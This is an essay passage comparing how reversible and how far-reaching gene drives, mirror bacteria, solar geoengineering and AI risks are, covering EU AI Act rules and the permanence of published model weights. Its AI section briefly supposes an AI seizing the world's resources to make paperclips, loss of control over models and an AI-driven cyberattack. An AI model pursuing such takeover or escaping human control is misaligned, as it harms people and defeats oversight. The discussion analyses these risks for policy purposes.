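Some gene drives occur naturally. One is *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects and passes from mother to offspring. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, the eggs die, so infected females leave more young and the infection spreads. The mosquito that carries dengue doesn't naturally have *Wolbachia*, but some strains of the bacterium make the mosquito much less able to transmit the virus. In 2018, Leftwich and colleagues described *Wolbachia* as the only gene drive system that anyone had used in an open release.

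One of these releases took place near Cairns, Australia, where residents raised infected mosquitoes at home. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* (Najjar, Normandin et al., 2018) reports that within a few months 80–90% of the local mosquitoes carried the bacterium. In Australian field trials, the strain established itself at two of three release sites and slowly spread outwards from them. Another strain blocked dengue almost completely in the laboratory, but it harmed the mosquitoes too much to establish itself in the wild.

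These *Wolbachia* releases involved no genetic engineering, yet they would be very hard to undo. Leftwich and colleagues think that clearing *Wolbachia* from a large population would take extremely large releases of uninfected males and females. By contrast, the company Oxitec engineered mosquitoes to carry a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood. They have no gene drive, and the gene should disappear soon after the releases stop. In a 2016 referendum, 65% of voters in Key Haven, Florida, opposed a trial of the Oxitec mosquitoes, while a nearby trial of sterile males carrying *Wolbachia* met no outcry. Voters may have had good reasons for preferring a method without genetic engineering, but that preference doesn't show which releases can be reversed.

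### Trials that can't stay small

Regulators normally test a new organism in a laboratory, then in a small enclosed trial, and then in a larger one. Naegeli and colleagues say this approach is difficult to apply to self-propagating drives, because an open trial has no clear boundary and there is a "current inability for recall". They suggest testing a related but self-limiting modification first. Such a trial could show whether the modified mosquitoes survive in the wild and whether the trait works, but not what happens when the trait persists for decades across a continent.

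Testing an organism on an island doesn't guarantee containment. In 1991 Australia imported a virus as a possible control for its invasive rabbits, and scientists tested it on Wardang Island, off the south coast. The virus reached the mainland in September 1995, possibly on wind-borne flies, and spread rapidly across the continent. Najjar and colleagues call this kind of biological control the nearest historical parallel to a self-propagating gene drive. The escape partly served the government's aim of reducing rabbit numbers, but scientists lost the chance to plan the release, and the virus later became less effective as milder strains evolved and rabbits developed resistance.

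In 2020, Naegeli and colleagues knew of no engineered gene-drive insect that had been tested in even a small confined field trial. The technology has since come closer to use. At a conference in June 2026, Tanzanian researchers called it a promising tool against malaria, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). A project at the country's Ifakara Health Institute aims to produce mosquitoes that can't transmit the parasite. In November, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa" and reported questions about who controls its risks and rules.

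A self-propagating gene drive could reach a whole species, and for now nobody could recall it. But it is hard to see how changing one mosquito species could end human life, so this isn't the kind of ruin for which Taleb and colleagues propose a near-ban. Governments also have to consider the benefits. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and those deaths are as irreversible as anything the drive might do. A removable design is preferable if it works nearly as well, but a drive that stays in one district won't clear malaria from a continent.

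### Overwriting one drive with another

Some researchers have proposed correcting a faulty gene drive by releasing a reversal drive, a second drive that would spread through the same population and replace or disable the first. Suppose the first drive stops mosquitoes from transmitting malaria but makes them better carriers of another disease. The reversal drive could switch off the gene responsible, and if it reached every modified population, the new harm would stop.

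However, the mosquitoes would still carry engineered DNA, some of it from the second release. Frieß and colleagues conclude that completely restoring the earlier state and genotype "seems impossible to date". A health ministry that only wanted to end the new disease risk could reasonably say that it had reversed the harm, but a conservation agency that wanted the original species back could not. Foreign governments might agree with the conservation agency. Najjar and colleagues warn that the arrival of a gene drive could give other countries grounds to restrict trade, and restrictions on engineered organisms wouldn't necessarily end when the trait disappeared.

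The ecosystem is even harder to restore. If a gene drive made mosquitoes scarce for several years and a bat that fed on them died out locally, a second drive that let the mosquitoes recover wouldn't bring back the bat. If the first drive had wiped out the mosquitoes, the second would have no population to spread through.

Releasing wild insects to remove a threshold-dependent drive comes closer to a full reversal, since it brings unmodified genes back. Frieß and colleagues object that even this "would not really reverse the damage done". They are right that it can't undo the illnesses people suffered in the meantime, but nearly every remedy has that limit, and ending a harm is still useful.

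A reversal drive also has to spread everywhere the first drive went, and the harm continues until it arrives. It needs its own safety testing, and if it is self-propagating, nobody could recall it either. A developer who presents a reversal drive as a safeguard should have built and tested it before releasing the first drive. Even with a tested drive, the developer should promise only to correct a particular trait, and should keep laboratory colonies of the original insect in case people later want more than that.

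### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have urged restraint with mirror bacteria before anyone has made one. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all of these reversed.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. The group included researchers who had long hoped to create them, and most of its members had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of molecules, so immune systems might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and many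 of the viruses and microbes that attack ordinary bacteria might be unable to harm it. It could then infect a wide range of animals and plants and persist in the environment between hosts. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they don't predict this outcome. They add that even a more limited spread could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm".

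The ways of limiting a gene drive wouldn't work here. A gene drive spreads through mating, so it stays within species that can interbreed, but bacteria reproduce by dividing, and this one might not need a particular host. Even a small release could spread, because there would be no threshold it had to reach, and there would be no wild relatives to add to dilute it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but Adamala and colleagues think they are very unlikely to stop or reverse the spread, because nobody could use them throughout the world's ecosystems. The plant scientist Jonathan Jones says in a statement from TSL, the British plant research institute, that even a very small amount of infection in plants would probably be irreversible. Developers could make the bacteria dependent on laboratory conditions, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard,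 and someone else could leave it out.

This is more than what Hansson calls a mere possibility, because Adamala and colleagues describe how the harm would come about, and there is evidence for some parts of their account. In experiments, for instance, mirror proteins don't reliably cause the body to produce antibodies.

The long record of life on Earth gives little reassurance about mirror bacteria, though Taleb and colleagues use it to dismiss worries about ordinary small disturbances. Evolution proceeds by small steps, and Adamala and colleagues explain that no series of such steps could reverse the handedness of a cell's molecules. If so, mirror bacteria have never evolved from the life we know. They are therefore a much clearer example of a top-down technology than an engineered maize plant.

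Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, raise one possible exception. An estimated 99% of microbes won't grow with current laboratory methods, so mirror microbes of separate origin could conceivably exist unnoticed. If they do, known life may already be able to cope with them. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence for this, and the consensus is that mirror life doesn't exist on Earth.

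### How far the sceptics disagree

Some scientists think the warning overstates the risks and expect nature to have defenses, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, which reports on an article in *Nature*. Andrew Ellington, in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, argues that mirror bacteria would be at a severe disadvantage against ordinary ones. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept that this is a handicap but think there is enough food without any handedness for mirror bacteria to grow in many places.

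Another objection is that immune systems have some defense against mirror bacteria. Some ordinary bacteria have mirror-image building blocks in their outer coats, and animals can make antibodies against them. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that mammals are "not completely defenseless", though they wouldn't want anyone's survival to depend on this partial response. The forum post *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the warning is about bacteria, and that mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat because they couldn't use our cells to reproduce.

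Scientists also disagree about how soon the danger could arise. The chemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond the reach of present-day science, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026).

These objections make a catastrophe less likely or more distant, and the one about competition could prove decisive, but none of them provides a way to recall a mirror bacterium if it spreads. The benefits of making one are also small, since its main use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine and research, which chemists can already make by other means. A one in a million chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, too many to justify a cheaper production method. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore leads to the same conclusion as the strict rule. The choice is harder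 with gene drives because delay means more deaths.

Researchers can also learn more without making the organism. *Microbial Primer*, a short review of the subject, recommends looking for indirect evidence instead of doing direct experiments, for example by studying how well ordinary bacteria cope with mirror-image nutrients. Adamala and colleagues would drop their objection to mirror life if compelling evidence showed that it was safe, and indirect studies let researchers look for such evidence without breaking a ban on creating it.

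### Policy in 2026

Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, when *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to create it. Experts' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 10 to 30 years. Attitudes have changed quickly, since governments were funding mirror-life projects as recently as 2019. Ornes writes that in February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting research for the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria were one of their strongest ideas.

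Imperiale and Casadevall apply three tests they devised for risky experiments on viruses. They ask whether the research addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the danger. Most work on mirror molecules passes. Mirror organisms fail the first test because there are safer ways to make the same products. They also fail the third because commercial production would be impractical in a maximum-security laboratory, and even a remote chance of escape would matter if it could threaten humanity's existence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* likewise rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. It calls on governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can cross them.

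Most of the remaining disagreement is over where to draw those lines. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most research into mirror molecules but would restrict a few of the steps closest to making a living cell. Ireland reports a warning from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of international experts, that progress in neighbouring fields could make mirror life possible without anyone intending it. That is a reason to restrict research at an earlier stage, but doing so would also stop more of the useful medical research. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

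Inspectors and funders can tell when someone has crossed a narrow line, but such lines still need the force of law. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks, but Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* argues that self-restraint among scientists won't be enough. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise American policymakers to start now on laws and treaties, which take years, and to treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

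Even a law may not keep an organism out if one group wants it badly enough. In 1996, New Zealand turned down an application to import the rabbit virus. Najjar and colleagues report that farmers smuggled it in a year later, through what were arguably the world's strictest biological border controls.

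## Is solar geoengineering reversible?

Solar geoengineering is a group of proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. The cooling would fade unless somebody kept renewing it, whereas a released organism can persist because it breeds.

The best-studied proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, where it would turn into tiny reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions also create these particles. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026) reports that Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent up 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half. Aircraft would have to deliver 8 to 16 million tonnes every year to keep the world 1°C cooler, according to *Solar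 radiation modification* (2025) by the Royal Society, Britain's science academy.

If the flights stopped, about 37% of the particles would be left after a year, 14% after two and 5% after three. In physical terms, the technology is therefore much easier to reverse than a self-propagating gene drive or CFCs, which can stay in the air for a century.

The particles used in solar geoengineering don't remove greenhouse gases from the air. About 40% of emitted carbon dioxide leaves the air within 20 years, but a fifth is still there after 1,000 years. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) therefore describes the warming that solar geoengineering offsets as "suppressed" rather than "avoided". *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on asset prices, uses the term "ecological debt" for the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that the carbon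 in the air would produce without geoengineering.

### How fast the warming returns

If an operator masked a lot of warming and then stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached anyway. Researchers call this termination shock. The Royal Society expects at least half of the masked warming to return within ten years, so the size of the rebound depends mainly on how much warming the particles were hiding. Suppose exactly half returns in that time, and greenhouse gases go on adding 0.35°C a decade, which Erbach gives as the current rate:

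| Warming masked | Rebound in ten years | Total warming in that decade | Compared with 0.35°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | 0.40°C | 1.1 times |
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 0.55°C | 1.6 times |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 0.85°C | 2.4 times |
| 2°C | 1.0°C | 1.35°C | 3.9 times |

The masked warming takes time to build up. At the same 0.35°C a decade, an operator who held the temperature steady would be masking 0.4°C after about eleven years and 2°C after 57. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, suggest that a termination shock becomes possible at roughly 0.4°C.

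Estimates of how fast temperatures would rebound after injections stopped differ widely. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* describes a scenario in which injections begin in 2035 and hold warming at 1.5°C while greenhouse gases keep rising. If the injections stop for good after some decades, the temperature rebounds over about ten years, at several times the ordinary rate of warming. climatechange.ie's *Solar geoengineering* reports a 2018 estimate of up to four times. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites Matthews and Caldeira (2007), who estimated up to 20 times the rate of warming at the time.

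Part of the difference may arise because researchers measure warming over different periods. Parker and Irvine cite model results in which about a quarter of the full response to a sudden change arrives in the first year. If particles masking 2°C of warming vanished at once, the planet would warm at about fifteen times the current rate in the first year, but at only about four times the current rate on average over ten years. Real particles take a year or more to fall out, so warming in the first year would be slower. These multiples are hard to interpret without the period and the amount of warming masked.

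New air-quality rules that cut the sulphur in ships' fuel have already ended a small amount of masking by accident. The sulphur had brightened clouds over the oceans, and some of the warming it hid appeared after the cut. Most of the model studies that the Royal Society reviewed estimated this warming at up to 0.03–0.08°C over about a decade. That is too little to count as a shock, and it fits the top row of the table.

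### Can planning prevent the shock?

Parker and Irvine think people have exaggerated the danger by modelling only the worst case, in which an operator masks decades of warming and then stops suddenly and permanently. A shock requires a large amount of masking, a sudden stop and a failure to restart for many months. After one month without flights, 92% of the particles would still be in the atmosphere. The Royal Society agrees that a break of a few months to a year, followed by a restart, shouldn't cause strong effects.

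Several countries could keep spare aircraft to restart solar geoengineering if it were interrupted. Parker and Irvine assume a high cost of $50 billion for the equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it. Even so, they calculate that the world economy would have to shrink by over 90% before restarting cost the twenty largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

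This is a strong answer to worries about terrorists, recessions and regional wars, but it doesn't cover a disaster that disables every capable country at once, such as a global nuclear war. Parker and Irvine acknowledge Baum and colleagues' (2013) argument that rapid warming after such a disaster could conceivably turn it into an extinction. That would be ruin in the strict sense, and it is the clearest way solar geoengineering could contribute to ruin. The probability of this outcome depends mostly on how likely the first disaster is.

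An operator can also stop gradually. Parker and Irvine would phase out each degree of cooling over 50 years to keep the rebound to 0.2°C a decade. But if greenhouse gases were still adding 0.35°C a decade, warming would total 0.55°C a decade, above the 0.5°C that they describe as likely to be dangerously rapid. A gentle phase-out is therefore possible only if governments have already cut emissions, and people are considering the technology because governments have failed to do so.

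The dispute is also about politics. Parker and Irvine expect that even opponents would prefer a slow end to a sudden one, just as opponents of a nuclear power station wouldn't want a meltdown. They also argue that if many countries could fly the missions, no single country could end them. However, opponents might be able to counter a deployment without anyone's agreement. Jones (2026) simulated one method, releasing coarse calcite particles so that the reflective particles grow, reflect less and fall sooner. The plan for resilience also works best if a few powerful countries agree, but Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while rules lag behind.

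Parker and Irvine have the better case on accidental stops. But they admit that their remedy makes a deliberate stop harder, because each spare fleet that protects the world from a sudden rebound in temperature also gives another government the means to continue the injections. A poor region where they caused droughts might have no way to stop the injections.

### Stopping the flights and ending the need for them

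People who call solar geoengineering reversible usually mean that an operator can reverse the intervention. That is true, and nearly all the particles are gone after about three years.

Stopping the injections would not reverse all their effects. The temperature would rise to the level set by greenhouse gases, which after fifty years of further emissions would be much higher than when the flights began. Extinctions caused by the rapid warming would be permanent, as would deaths from any drought the injections had caused.

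Dependence is the hardest part of solar geoengineering to reverse. A world that was masking 2°C of warming would need the flights to continue, even if everyone regretted starting them. Steroid tablets can create a similar dependence. They leave the body quickly, but a patient who has taken them for months has to reduce the dose slowly because the body has cut its own steroid production.

To stop the injections without accepting the warming they mask, people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each trillion tonnes warms the world by roughly 0.45°C, so ending the need to mask 1°C would mean removing about 2.2 trillion tonnes, or more than fifty years of current emissions. Erbach reports that even with ambitious emissions cuts, injections would have to continue for around a century before the temperature could settle at 1.5°C without them. The commitment is irreversible only in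 the relative sense, but nearly everyone alive when it began would die before it ended.

Dependence also grows without any single decision to create it. Stopping in the first year would do almost no harm, but forty years later, the same yearly work would be masking 1.4°C of warming. A government that approved the programme because it could stop at any time could no longer rely on that reason by then, so any promise to stop should include a limit on how much warming the operator may mask.

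### Global cooling with local losers

The cooling would be global. Winds spread the particles around a hemisphere within a few months, so no country could cool only itself. But the effects would vary by region. The Royal Society expects global rainfall to fall more than it would if emissions cuts produced the same cooling, and it can't say with confidence which regions would do worse. Much depends on where aircraft release the particles. In models, injections at the equator greatly reduce rain nearby, while injections at about 30° north and south cool the planet more evenly.

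A method applied over a smaller area can still do harm far away. Another proposal, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over chosen parts of the ocean. In simulations, brightening clouds over the south-east Atlantic makes the Amazon warmer and drier. "Global" and "local" may describe where people use a technology, where it has effects or whom it harms, and these can differ.

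Researchers are only starting to work out who would lose from solar geoengineering. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, September 2026) provides a dataset for studying how the effects might vary from place to place.

### Designed, but possible in small steps

Stratospheric aerosol injection is top-down in Taleb and colleagues' sense, since engineers would design it to produce one intended effect. But an operator could start with a very small dose and increase it slowly. The *SAI Research Roadmap*, from the non-profit research group Reflective, sets out phases with gates between them: studies of existing evidence, small outdoor experiments, a test of how the particles spread around the world, and finally "monitored cooling".

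These steps would be gradual but not local. A farmer can try a new seed in one field and compare it with the next, but researchers would have no untreated atmosphere for comparison. The effects of small doses are also hard to detect. The Royal Society cites an estimate that a three-month experiment in the tropics would need to be three times as large as the Pinatubo eruption for satellites to confidently detect its effect on the Earth's energy balance.

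Regional effects are even harder to detect. Four simulations of Beijing's climate used identical emissions and injections and differed only in natural variation. Over the first ten years of injections, the city kept warming in some runs, while in others its temperature levelled off or recovered. Officials who saw only one of these outcomes could easily have credited or blamed the injections for the weather.

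Slow detection weakens Parker and Irvine's argument that a slow increase, with careful monitoring, would probably reveal any serious damage before a shock became possible. An operator who offset all new warming would reach 0.4°C of cooling in about eleven years, but might need decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence. Raising the dose more slowly would leave more time to look for problems but produce less cooling. A slow increase would still reveal large or unexpected faults, such as particles that clumped together or drifted to the wrong latitudes.

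### Irreversible harm on both sides

A rule against irreversible harm doesn't settle whether to use solar geoengineering, because climate change is partly irreversible too. Buhr and colleagues note that the IPCC's latest synthesis report lists extinctions and the disappearance of mountain glaciers among irreversible losses. Erbach adds tipping points, such as the melting of the polar ice sheets and the loss of the Amazon rainforest, and says that people have invoked the precautionary principle both to restrict and to justify research on solar geoengineering.

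Taleb and colleagues advise removing the cause of a threat, which favours cutting emissions over adding an intervention. This is good advice, but it doesn't deal with the carbon dioxide already in the air. Supporters of temporary use propose "peak shaving", in which injections hold the temperature down only while emissions fall and people remove carbon. If removal goes as planned, there is less warming to offset and the injections end. Otherwise the programme becomes permanent, and nobody could know at the start whether that would happen.

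The cooling would also leave some harms in place. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists the objection that cooling would not stop or reverse ocean acidification, sea-level rise or polar ice loss. The Royal Society agrees about acidification but thinks the sea would probably rise less with the cooling than without it. The WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) warns of unintended effects on the ozone layer, which is still recovering from CFCs.

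A government therefore has to compare the two sets of risks, including how likely each is and how long it would last. The Royal Society concluded in October 2025 that solar geoengineering should not be the main response to climate change and could "at best" supplement emissions cuts. It took no position on further research. The same month, the French Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on deployment and opposed research devoted to the methods, because such research might make them seem normal.

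Erbach finds no country that promotes large-scale use. Parties to the UN's biodiversity convention reaffirmed a de facto moratorium in November 2024, and all 54 African countries restated their support for a non-use agreement in July 2025. In April 2026 the EU's member governments called for a moratorium on deployment and for full application of the precautionary principle. Four US states have banned outdoor experiments. Meanwhile, a British agency is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling methods, and the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop particles and ways of delivering them.

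A moratorium is easier to reverse than deployment, since governments can lift it and injections would begin to cool the surface within a couple of years. The delay would do more harm if the world crossed a tipping point in the meantime. Suitable aircraft would take around a decade to develop, which would lengthen the delay, so a government that wanted the option in an emergency would have to start building them well before it knew whether to use them.

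## How do these categories apply to artificial intelligence?

European law on artificial intelligence already uses versions of two of the three distinctions, reach and reversibility. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

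Taleb and colleagues left it unclear whether a harm is systemic when it reaches people only because they all use the same product. The Act's definition includes such harms, since a fault in a model can pass into every product built on it. But the definition excludes any harm that older models could cause just as easily, however far it spreads.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. It is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An appendix to the Code treats the Act's three conditions as essential and adds six characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic:

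- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can develop faster than people can respond;
- it can set off other risks or chain reactions;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A risk can therefore be systemic even if its effects would end within a month. The Code's description of "difficult or impossible to reverse" covers permanent changes (the categorical sense of irreversibility) and lasting ones that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair (the relative sense). It sets no threshold in years or money, and it gives no formula for combining the six characteristics. The characteristics matter mostly for less familiar risks, because developers must always assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks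 and harmful manipulation.

The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, but only to make developers consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code calls for proportionate precautions. This is much closer to ordinary risk management than to a near-ban.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and so falls under the rules, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Like top-down design, the amount of computation is a fact about how a technology was made, so officials can check it before any harm occurs. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as a sign of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute page, the drafters assumed the rules would apply to about 5–15 companies, and hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Most of those would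 no longer be among the most advanced.

### The two-day deadline

The word "irreversible" has a more direct effect after something goes wrong. Developers who sign the Code must send officials a first report within a set time of learning that their model played a part:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model | 5 days |
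| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines make more sense as a guide to where a fast response would help than as a ranking of harms by permanence. Death is as irreversible as any harm, yet it has the third-shortest deadline. Officials can't help someone who has died, but they may be able to stop a failing power grid from shutting down hospitals.

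If that is the purpose, "irreversible" is the wrong test. Suppose an AI system's error cuts off a city's water. After two days, nobody may know whether engineers will restore the supply within a week. On a strict reading, a company that expects them to succeed could wait past the two-day deadline to report, even though officials could help most during those first days. Requiring a quick report of every serious disruption would solve the problem, but officials would receive more reports of failures that were already over.

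The wording comes from the Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the same two-day limit for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to run infrastructure or screen job applicants. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on those reports, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it doesn't cover the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models.

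### Replacing the label with a probability

Researchers have proposed more detailed schemes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates six risks on seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm;
- whether it comes from a model's abilities or its failures;
- whether people or AI systems cause it;
- whether one system is involved or several;
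- whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback and cascades;
- whether the harm reaches outsiders;
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

The dimensions are meant to help identify remedies. For example, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but does little about an unintended cascade.

The scheme is less useful for telling local harms from global ones. In it, "reach" means whether a harm falls on people outside the chain of activity that caused it. Chin rates a sudden loss of control that ends in human extinction as "internalized", and pollution from data centres as "externalized". Reading these ratings as local and global would put the two harms in the wrong order. The ratings are odd even by Chin's own definition, since most victims of an extinction would have had no part in causing it. Reversibility isn't one of the seven dimensions,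 although Chin cites earlier work that includes it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deal with permanence directly. They distinguish three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. Instead of labelling a catastrophe reversible or irreversible, they ask how likely it is to lead to one of these endpoints. The total risk is then

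(chance of catastrophe × chance of a permanent endpoint if it happens) + chance of a permanent endpoint without a catastrophe.

The last term is there because, even without any single disaster, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back.

With invented figures, the calculation for three risks might look like this:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a permanent endpoint if it happens | Chance of a permanent endpoint without one | Existential risk |
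|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on power grids | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 0% | – | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first two risks are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but the pandemic poses twenty times as much existential risk. A government that looked only at the chance of catastrophe would rank them equally and miss the third. Taleb and colleagues' rule would also rank the first two equally, because it doesn't depend on how large the chance is.

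The formula also shows that preparing for recovery can reduce existential risk as much as prevention can. Halving either the chance of a pandemic or the chance that its damage is permanent would cut its existential risk from 0.4% to 0.2%. Prevention would also save the people whom even a recoverable pandemic would kill.

The middle column can mislead officials who look at it alone. In 10,000 possible futures with the pandemic figures above, 200 have a catastrophe, and 40 of those catastrophes are permanent. Suppose a safeguard prevents 120 of the recoverable catastrophes and 10 of the permanent ones. That leaves 70 catastrophes, 30 of them permanent, so the chance that a catastrophe is permanent rises from 20% to 43% even though the existential risk falls from 0.4% to 0.3%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this effect and recommend comparing the total risk.

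They offer no estimates, and the second column would be very hard to fill in because nobody has seen a civilisation fail to recover from a worldwide collapse. They also note that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. The method is useful because people have to defend two claims separately. For instance, evidence that AI could help someone attack a power grid is not evidence that society could never rebuild one.

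### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can release an AI model in two ways, one much easier to undo than the other. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

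The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in two stages. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that customers could use the model through the company's own services, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that the weights were available. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model before the weights were released, but not afterwards, because open models "can't be recalled once they are downloaded" (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

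| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping further use | The developer can do it | Nobody can reach every copy |
| Correcting a fault | The developer can correct it for everyone | Only users who choose a newer version get the correction |
| Harm already done | Remains | Remains |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, which limits who can use it, but many companies and governments own or can rent that equipment.

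Developers have to take precautions before publishing a model, because nobody can correct every copy afterward. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

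Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By that standard it succeeded, since a rival open model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test. But the standard rises whenever any company publishes a more capable model, and it can't fall because nobody can withdraw the models already in circulation.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but the resulting harm may be reversible. If software makers repair the flaws that a published model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous even though every copy still exists. This defence is weaker when the target is harder to repair, as with the human body's vulnerability to a new disease. Publication also has benefits that depend on its permanence. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it.

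Hosted models are easier to withdraw, but three things limit how much protection this gives. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall the stolen copy. People may also depend on the model. If hospitals and power companies couldn't work without it, switching it off would itself cause a disaster, much as suddenly ending solar geoengineering would. Finally, withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model on known computers is often practical and effective, but it may not stop other people and systems from acting on what the model has already produced. A bank can disconnect a model that wrongly refused thousands of mortgages, but some applicants will have lost the houses they wanted to buy.

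### One disaster or many small ones

Writers on AI commonly separate existential risks from social risks such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that they usually do so by asking whether a harm is local and whether people can recover from it. She argues that classifying each harm separately can miss how existential risks develop.

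Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it involves a sudden, large event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is an AI system far more capable than people that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Each disruption makes society less able to withstand the next, unlike in cumulative harm, where the losses are separate.

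Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 10, and a shock of size 5 arrives every few years. Each new AI-related problem, such as a loss of trust in news or a power grid that nobody can run by hand, lowers the limit by 1. The society still survives every shock after five problems, when the limit is 5, but the sixth lowers it to 4 and the next shock overwhelms the society. An official examining each problem separately would have classified all six as local and recoverable.

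Kasirzadeh imagines such a process in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, people don't trust official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

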